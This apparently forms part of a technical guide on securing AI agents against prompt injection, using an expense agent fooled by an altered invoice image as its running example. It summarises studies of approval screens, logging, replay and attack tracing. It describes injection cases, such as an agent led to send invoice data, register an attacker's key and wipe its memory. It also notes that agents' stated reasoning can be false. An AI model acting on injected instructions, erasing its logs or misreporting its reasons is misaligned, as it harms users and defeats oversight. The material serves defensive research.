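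If a check fails, AgentVisor sends the agent an explanation and gives it one chance to correct the call. In a test of injections in outside content, the agent completed 66.67% of the users' tasks with this correction step and 13.33% when AgentVisor only blocked the call. However, the published procedure runs the corrected call without checking it again, so a call that repeated the mistake would run. Developers should check the corrected call too.

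The paper gives an overall attack success rate of 0.65% and an average utility loss of 1.45%. The loss appears to average a 2.9-point drop on one set of harmless tasks and no drop on the other. On harmless tasks with tools, AgentVisor took about 1.4 times as long as the undefended agent.

The 0.65% isn't directly comparable with Agent-Sentry's results, which cover only injections that had worked on an undefended agent. AgentVisor's figures include many that would have failed anyway. Against the strongest indirect attack on GPT-4o, AgentVisor cut the success rate from 45.14% to 0.69%, a reduction of about 98%. Against the simplest one, it cut the rate only from 2.78% to 1.69%, and the agent completed fewer of the users' tasks than it did without the defense.

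Ying and colleagues tested only manually written text attacks and left images to future work. For the expense agent, the second model would need something to compare the account number with. If the agent has already looked up the supplier's record, the second model can find the right number in the history. Otherwise, the request to pay the attached invoice gives the second model no reason to object.

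### Asking the user

When the rules can't determine whether an argument may be used, the harness can ask a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found this kind of run-time approval in 15 of the 21 agent systems it reviewed. How much protection approval gives depends on what the person sees and how often they are asked.

#### What the person has to see

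Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about whether to approve an agent's requests. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens, and half of the requests were unsafe. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right.

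| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

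The last screen showed, for example, that the attachment contained data from the full invoices and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with this screen than with the log, but the advantage is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Showing people the arguments, the restriction and the history in any form produced the larger gain. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

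Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the user's original words, the exact call that will run, its overall effect, and links to the evidence, with any gaps clearly marked. The details should come from the harness's records, not the model's summary.

For a payment, the screen also needs to show the employee the account number in the supplier's record, with a clear notice that it differs from the one in the proposed payment. Showing the altered invoice beside the proposed payment would make matters worse, because the two numbers would match.

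The approval must also apply only to the call that the person saw. IntentFlow computes a digital fingerprint of the tool name and arguments after its checks and verifies it just before the call runs. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) ties confirmation to a fingerprint in the same way, so changing any argument cancels the approval. *LEANGUARD* (2026) also ties the confirmation to the current state of the company's data and allows only one use. The check against current data matters if `pay_invoice` looks up the account itself, since someone could change the supplier's record after the employee approves the payment. LeanGuard also takes facts from the company's own systems, so a note saying that the customer has already approved has no effect, and a forged approval stamp would fail for the same reason.

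#### Habitual approval

The volunteers knew their job was to judge requests, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. An employee who approves invoices all year may never see a fraudulent one. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to be the main risk when violations are rare, but their experiment doesn't measure it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. These reports show that people turn the safeguard off, which has the same effect as automatic approval in Gemini CLI, but they can't show how often people approve harmful requests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*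 (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that deliberately cause it. For example, a dishonest supplier could send a series of invoices with trivial discrepancies until the employee stopped reading the warnings.

The best remedy is probably to ask a person less often. The expense agent could pay without asking when the supplier, account, order and delivery note all agree and the amount is small, refuse when the account contradicts the record, and ask when a document is missing. Hossain and colleagues found that automatic checks can replace much of the human review. With one agent, their monitor reduced the attacks that caused harm from 52 of 120 to 6 without any human decision, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100.

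For the questions that remain, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers and choosing people with the right expertise. It also recommends against choosing reviewers who benefit from approval. The employee who ordered the paper and wants it delivered is therefore a poor choice to approve a payment to an account the company has never used.

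## What traces and logs can and cannot prove

Some bad payments will get past every check and approver, and the company will then have to work out what happened. In the altered invoice example, the real supplier might call six weeks later to ask why it hasn't been paid. The employee doesn't remember anything unusual about the approval, and the model retains nothing from the run, so the investigator can use only what the harness and the company's other systems stored.

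### The records an investigator needs

The investigator needs both the original photograph and the version the model received, because resizing can change which text is legible and either version alone could mislead. If the provider's service does the resizing, the company never has the final image, but it can keep the file it sent, the model's name and the detail setting, and estimate the final image from the provider's published rules. The log should also show how the file arrived, for example as an employee's upload or as an attachment from a particular sender.

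In a routed system, several steps lie between the photograph and the payment, so the harness should record the vision model's description, the information the router used, the router's choice and the exact version of each model. It should also record the system prompt, the tool definitions and settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Without these records, nobody can repeat the run under the same conditions.

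The log should record the payment call twice, once as the model proposed it and once as the harness executed it. If the account numbers differ, some software changed the number after the model had finished, and the photograph is probably not the cause. For an approval, the log should contain what the screen displayed, who approved the call and when, and the call's fingerprint. The harness should also store what each tool returned. The supplier's record may have changed since the payment, so the investigator needs the account number that the lookup returned at the time.

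### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does. It represents a run as a trace made up of spans, each covering one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists what these spans should contain. The table follows the version published before the project moved the conventions elsewhere in June 2026.

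| Information | Status in the conventions |
|---|---|
| Model requested | Required if available |
| Model that responded | Recommended |
| Number of input and output tokens | Recommended |
| Temperature | Recommended |
| Tool name and call identifier | Recommended |
| Messages sent to the model, which may include images | Off by default |
| The model's replies, including proposed tool calls | Off by default |
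| System prompt and tool definitions | Off by default |
| Arguments and result of an executed tool call | Off by default |
| Approvals | No field listed for model or tool calls |

A default trace of the fraudulent payment could show which model responded and that `pay_invoice` then ran without an error. It would not contain the photograph, the payee, the account or the amount. The input token count might be far too high for a short typed request, which would suggest that the input included an image but would not identify it.

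The trace might not contain the payment. Application code runs `pay_invoice` directly, as it often does with tools, and automatic recording may not cover such tools. OpenTelemetry therefore encourages developers to add spans for them by hand.

Developers can turn on recording of the missing content. The database company Greptime (2026) notes that OpenTelemetry's add-on for OpenAI's Python library also captures prompts and responses only when this is turned on. The content can go into the spans themselves, or into a separate store with a reference in each span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also describes an optional event that can hold inputs and outputs independently of the traces. The software may still shorten or filter messages, so a developer should check that a full-size image is recorded intact.

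Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the conventions still had the status "Development" and no official release as of 21 August 2026, so names and defaults may change. An investigator also can't assume that two products supporting OpenTelemetry store the same kinds of data, because existing software may continue to follow an older version.

### The privacy cost of keeping images

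OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default because prompts and responses are often large and sensitive. Its stated reasons also include storage costs, regulation, and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data. These concerns are greater for images. An invoice can contain names, signatures and bank details, and a screenshot also captures anything else on the screen, such as a colleague's email. Software can delete a known field from a text record, but in a picture it first has to find the sensitive part. Redaction can also destroy evidence. If the harness blacks out account numbers before storing invoices, the investigator loses the one detail that matters in this case.

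Storing only a cryptographic hash of the image, a short fingerprint computed from the file, takes up less space than storing the image itself. If the altered invoice is still in the accounts mailbox, a matching hash shows that it is the file the agent processed. But a hash can't restore a lost image, and a re-encoded copy will have a completely different hash.

For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends external storage, which can have its own access controls. The expense agent could store the image there for every run that requests a payment, and keep less data for runs that only answer a question about a total. The company would delete the images after a fixed period. Thirty days would have been too short here, because the supplier took six weeks to complain.

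Sampling can cause a similar loss. Companies often keep only a fraction of their traces to save money, and a random 10% sample would on average lose the traces of nine out of ten fraudulent payments. OpenTelemetry's design lets software upload content whether or not the system keeps the trace, so an image could survive without the record of what the agent did with it. The company should therefore exempt payment runs from sampling.

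### Recorded, inferred and declared links

Even a complete log does not show how its entries relate to each other. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing agents and classifies each link between two entries by how it came to exist.

| Kind of link | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented | The harness records it during the run | The model's input included this photograph |
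| Inferred | A person or a model works it out afterwards | The payment depended on the photograph |
| Declared | The agent reports it | The model wrote that it took the amount from the purchase order |

A harness can always record that a model call used an input, but it can't record whether the output depended on that input, because that would require knowing what the model would have produced had the input been different. The survey allows one exception, for steps that the harness starts automatically. If the harness runs the agent whenever an attachment arrives, the log can establish that the attachment triggered the run, though not that anything in the attachment caused the payment.

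The order of events doesn't prove which source the model used either, and the survey deliberately excludes temporal order from its list of relations. If a photograph enters the input at 10:02 and a payment follows at 10:03, the model could have copied the account number from the photograph, a saved note or a supplier record.

If the log shows that the paid account number matches the photograph and differs from the supplier record, by far the most likely explanation is that the agent copied it from the photograph. A random eight-digit number would match with a probability of one in 100 million. This is still an inference, but few investigators would ask for more evidence. A matching amount is much weaker evidence, because the purchase order may contain the same total.

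Dependence is also different from justification. Wang and colleagues say that one entry supports another only if its content gives a good reason for the other. The criminal's account number determined where the money went but gave no good reason to send it there. An audit that records only what influenced the payment would not distinguish the altered invoice from an honest one.

### What the model says about its own reasons

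Many agents write out their reasoning before a tool call. The survey classifies links taken from this text as "declared", the weakest kind. The text is model output, not an observation of the computation behind the call. It may cite a passage the model did not use, or omit a stored note that affected the call.

The log can sometimes disprove the model's explanation. If the model wrote that it had checked the account against the supplier records, and the log is complete but contains no lookup, the statement is false. If there was a lookup, the log still can't show that the model compared the two numbers. The model also writes its explanation with the photograph in its input, so a hostile image can influence the explanation as well as the payment. The explanation is useful for deciding what to examine next, but it shouldn't be the only evidence for a conclusion.

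#### Citations that software can check

Declared links become more useful if someone can check them. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a vision-language model to attach a citation to each sentence of its answers. The citation names a tool call, the piece of its output that supports the sentence, and one of three relations: quotation, compression or inference. A citation is valid only if it passes three checks:

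*v* = *v*_call × *v*_source × *v*_relation

Each factor is 1 or 0. The tool call must exist, its output must contain the quoted evidence, and the evidence must support the sentence in the stated way. During reinforcement learning, a single invalid citation reduced the whole answer's reward to zero, even if the answer was correct.

The trained TRACER model answered 78.23% of 2,550 test questions correctly, scored 93.61% on traceability and made 3,486 tool calls. A version trained to use the same tools without citations answered 70.94% correctly and made 4,949 calls. Citations can also help a person read a trace. In one example, an earlier version of TRACER described an image, ran OCR on it and searched the web to find out when a manufacturer entered motorcycle racing. No sentence in the answer cited the OCR output, so that call apparently contributed nothing, which a plain list of tool calls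 would not have shown.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a valid citation doesn't prove that the model internally used the evidence. While building their training data, they removed pieces of cited evidence and discarded examples in which the answer and citations stayed the same. This tested the training examples but not the finished model's answers. Some of the checks also rely on a language model's judgement.

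TRACER's citations cover sentences in an answer, not tool arguments. If a developer extended the method to the arguments of `pay_invoice`, the investigator would learn sooner that the account number came from the altered invoice. But the citation would be valid and would not have stopped the payment.

### Replaying the payment

An investigator may need counterfactual replay for a different fraud. The company finds it paid for paper that never arrived. The invoice has an approval stamp that nobody there remembers adding. The payee, account and amount all came from the company's own records. The log shows that the stamped invoice was in the input and that a payment followed. Only a replay without the stamp can test whether the stamp made a difference.

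The investigator restores the messages, tool definitions, model version and settings as they were just before the payment. The harness supplies stored tool results instead of calling the tools again, and it doesn't execute any call the model proposes. The investigator then runs the step 20 times with the original image and 20 times with the stamp masked. A run counts only if the model proposes the same tool with the same arguments.

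| Image | Runs proposing the same payment | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 | 69.9% to 97.2% |
| Stamp masked | 1 of 20 | 0.9% to 23.6% |

If masking made no difference, a split at least this uneven in the expected direction would occur about three times in 100 million. This is strong evidence that, under the replay conditions, the payment depends on that part of the image.

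Something other than the missing stamp could have caused the drop, such as the presence of a grey rectangle on the invoice, which is unusual. The investigator should run the step again with a rectangle of the same size over a blank part of the page. If the payments continue, the rectangle alone is probably not the cause.

Zhang and colleagues keep the same things fixed when their AgentSentry defence replays steps in a live agent, and they also require every argument to match. In their experiments, AgentSentry ran each condition only once, with settings intended to make the model's output repeatable. A single run saves time when a user is waiting, but an investigator has more time and needs repeated runs to see how much the model's behaviour varies.

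#### What the replay leaves open

The replay doesn't show whether the stamp was malicious. A genuine stamp on an honest invoice could produce the same 18 and 1, because an agent that pays approved invoices is supposed to respond to approval stamps. The replay also doesn't show who added the stamp, since the model would respond the same way whether it was the supplier, an employee or someone who intercepted the invoice. To find out, the investigator needs other evidence, such as an earlier copy of the file or a statement from the person whose name is on the stamp.

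A replay also can't establish what caused the original payment, which happened only once. The model proposed the payment in one of the 20 masked runs, so the original could have been a rare run in which it would have paid anyway. Conditions may also have changed. If the provider has updated or retired the model, the replay tests its replacement. OpenTelemetry has a field for the random seed that some services accept, but reusing a seed only makes the same result more likely.

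Masking a region works for a stamp or a sentence, but an attacker who computes pixel changes can spread them across the whole picture. The investigator could instead compare how the agent responds to the original and to a heavily compressed copy, since compression disrupts many such changes. If the agent made fewer payments with the compressed copy, the result would be harder to interpret than with masking, because compression can also make genuine text unreadable.

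### Tracing an attack back through the logs

The investigator in these examples already knows which image to examine, but after an incident in a busy agent, an investigator may know only that the agent made a strange tool call. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that starts from such a call and searches the logs for the content that caused it.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to GitHub. A hidden instruction on the release page makes the agent register the attacker's access key, read emails, verify the GitHub account and clear its working memory, all while it continues the user's task. These four calls needn't share any data, so tracing values from one call to the next would not connect them.

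AgentTracer reconstructs the attack in five steps:

1. It finds the suspicious call in the logs and takes the section that begins with the user request just before it.
2. A language model reads the agent's stated reasoning and extracts which web page, email or other item led to each call. AgentTracer keeps only links that match calls the agent successfully made.
3. It works out what the request authorizes, with the help of a set of rules for 11 types of operation. Sending a file, for example, permits finding and reading it first.
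4. It marks a call as misaligned if the action, its target or a condition on it conflicts with that authorization.
5. It follows the misaligned calls backwards from the suspicious one. If the chain begins with outside content, AgentTracer reports that content as the source of the injection.

The researchers tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful text injections, mixed with five months of ordinary activity from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. That activity contained 1,800 requests and 9,000 tool calls. An attack had about three calls, so ordinary calls outnumbered the calls in any one attack by roughly 3,000 to 1. AgentTracer found the exact log line where the injection entered in 94.17% of cases. On average, it recovered 90.25% of the calls in an attack, and 93.56% of the calls it reported belonged to the attack.

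In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, AgentTracer found the entry point in 94% of cases, while the best alternative found it in 76%. Codex found it in 70% when the researchers simply asked it to trace the attack. NeuroTaint, the provenance tracker, detected 98% of the attacks but found the entry point in only 40%.

AgentTracer receives the suspicious call at the start and discards everything outside the relevant request, so it never has to find one bad call among thousands. This makes the task easier than the 3,000-to-1 ratio suggests. When the researchers had a language model search the full history instead, accuracy fell only from 91% to 89%, though the analysis took 31% longer and used 51% more tokens. The result is good evidence that AgentTracer can reconstruct a known incident, but not that it can discover one.

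The tests also do not establish how often AgentTracer reports an injection when there was none. Every log in the tracing tests contained a real attack. In 100 logs without an attack, AgentTracer wrongly marked 3.52% of legitimate steps as misaligned, but the researchers did not run the backward search on those logs. The same 100 logs contained 25 steps in which the agent had strayed from the request without being attacked. If an agent misread a legitimate invoice and paid the wrong supplier, AgentTracer might trace the mistake to the invoice and report an injection.

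#### Limits for images

AgentTracer looks for instructions in natural language, and its tests included no images. It might find a legible sentence in a photograph if the agent's reasoning mentioned it, but computed pixel changes would leave no instruction to find. The method also needs reasoning records, which some agents don't provide. When the researchers connected calls by their order in time instead of by declared links, accuracy fell from 91% to 74%. AgentTracer thus depends on declared links, although it reduces the risk of relying on them by checking them against the calls in the log.

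The expense agent raises two further problems. AgentTracer labels content as external when a tool returns it, but the employee's photograph arrives in the user's message, so a developer would have to add that label. AgentTracer also lets a document supply missing details when the user refers to it. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a request to pay the bill in a file authorizes the file to provide the payee and the amount. AgentTracer would probably treat the account number on the altered invoice as authorized too, and so find nothing wrong.

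### Attacks that leave an ordinary trace

Other tools check the trace for signs of an attack while the agent is running. Zhang and colleagues compared AgentSentry with three of them. AgentArmor analyses the trace much as a security tool analyses a program, TraceAegis looks for unusual behaviour, and ProvSEEK uses a language model to reconstruct where information came from. The hardest attacks for all three resembled tool documentation, naming real tools and suggesting plausible arguments, so the agent's steps could look like normal work. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded.

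| Defence | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 73.6% | 60.7% |
| AgentArmor | 1.4% | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| TraceAegis | 3.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| ProvSEEK | 31.4% | 47.9% | 45.7% |

AgentArmor failed against some of these documentation-style attacks but stopped every attack of the other two types tested. Zhang and colleagues explain that a sequence of calls can remain valid even when the reason for choosing it has shifted from the user's goal to the attacker's. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately. Checking traces can still help, since AgentArmor and TraceAegis both stopped more than nine in ten of the documentation-style attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo. However, TraceAegis also interfered with 34% to 36% of harmless tasks, compared with 9% to 11% for AgentArmor.

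ProvSEEK gave no protection against these attacks on GPT-4o. Harmless and malicious content can arrive through the same permitted tool, so their recorded histories may look identical.

A log of tool calls can look normal even when an injection succeeds. In one case from the study, a user asked an agent to compare hotels in Paris and London, and a hotel review contained an instruction to recommend a different hotel. Without a defence, the agent made the expected calls and completed the comparison, but added the attacker's recommendation to its answer.

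The altered invoice is similar, because its trace differs from an honest one only in the value of `account`.

### Whether the log itself is reliable

AgentTracer assumes that nobody has altered the logs. An employee who helped the criminal might have a reason to alter them, and a company in a dispute with its bank or supplier may have to convince people who don't trust its records. Wang and colleagues found no report of signed or tamper-evident traces in the descriptions of the agent-tracing systems they reviewed, so anyone relying on a trace from those systems has to trust whoever holds it. The researchers chose the 71 works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they could have missed a system that has this protection.

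A hash chain is a common way to make later changes detectable. Each new record *r*ₙ receives a hash that also depends on the previous one:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ)

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. If someone changes the account number in record 40, its hash changes, and so do all the hashes after it. Anyone who can rewrite the whole log could recompute them, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. Comparing the log with the outside copy would then reveal the change, as well as any deletion from the end of the log of records covered by the last hash sent.

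A digital signature provides evidence of who produced a record, as long as the signing key is secure. Attestation adds a signed statement, often backed by special hardware, about which software was running. This could help show that the company's approved harness, not a modified copy, wrote the log.

None of these methods corrects a false record. If the harness stored the wrong image or never recorded the approval, a hash chain would preserve the error. The timing of the signature also matters, because OpenTelemetry allows software to modify messages before recording them, for example to remove personal details. A signature added afterwards would cover only the modified version. The harness should therefore compute the hash of the image as soon as the file arrives.

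Hashes can also reduce the conflict between keeping evidence and protecting privacy. If the chain contains only the hash of each image, and the images are stored separately, the company can delete them on schedule without breaking the chain.

The agent should have no tool that can edit its own log. In the GitHub example from Yao and colleagues, the attack ended by clearing the agent's working memory, which would have erased useful evidence if the company had relied on that memory. The saved state used for a replay also needs protection. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can tamper with an agent's state when software saves and restores it, and a replay from an altered state would not test the original run.

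### Which questions the evidence can settle

| Question | Settled by | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Was the image in the model's input? | Logs | Only if the harness recorded the input messages |
| Which model proposed the payment? | Logs | Requires the exact version of each model in a routed system |
| Did the harness execute the call that the model proposed? | Logs | Requires the arguments of both |
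| What did the employee see and approve? | Logs | Requires the displayed values, not only the click |
| Did the account number match the supplier record? | Logs | Requires the record as it was at the time |
| Has anyone changed the log since the payment? | Logs | Only with tamper-evident records and a hash held elsewhere |
| Would the agent propose the same payment without the stamp? | Replay only | Applies to the replayed model and settings |
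| Which part of the image does the payment depend on? | Replay only | Requires several masks, and may fail for changes spread across the picture |
| Did the stamp cause the original payment? | Unsettled | Replay can make this likely but can't repeat the original event |
| Did the model's stated reason match its actual computation? | Unsettled | Logs can disprove some statements but can't confirm the reason |
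| Who added the stamp, and did they intend to deceive? | Unsettled | Requires evidence from outside the agent |
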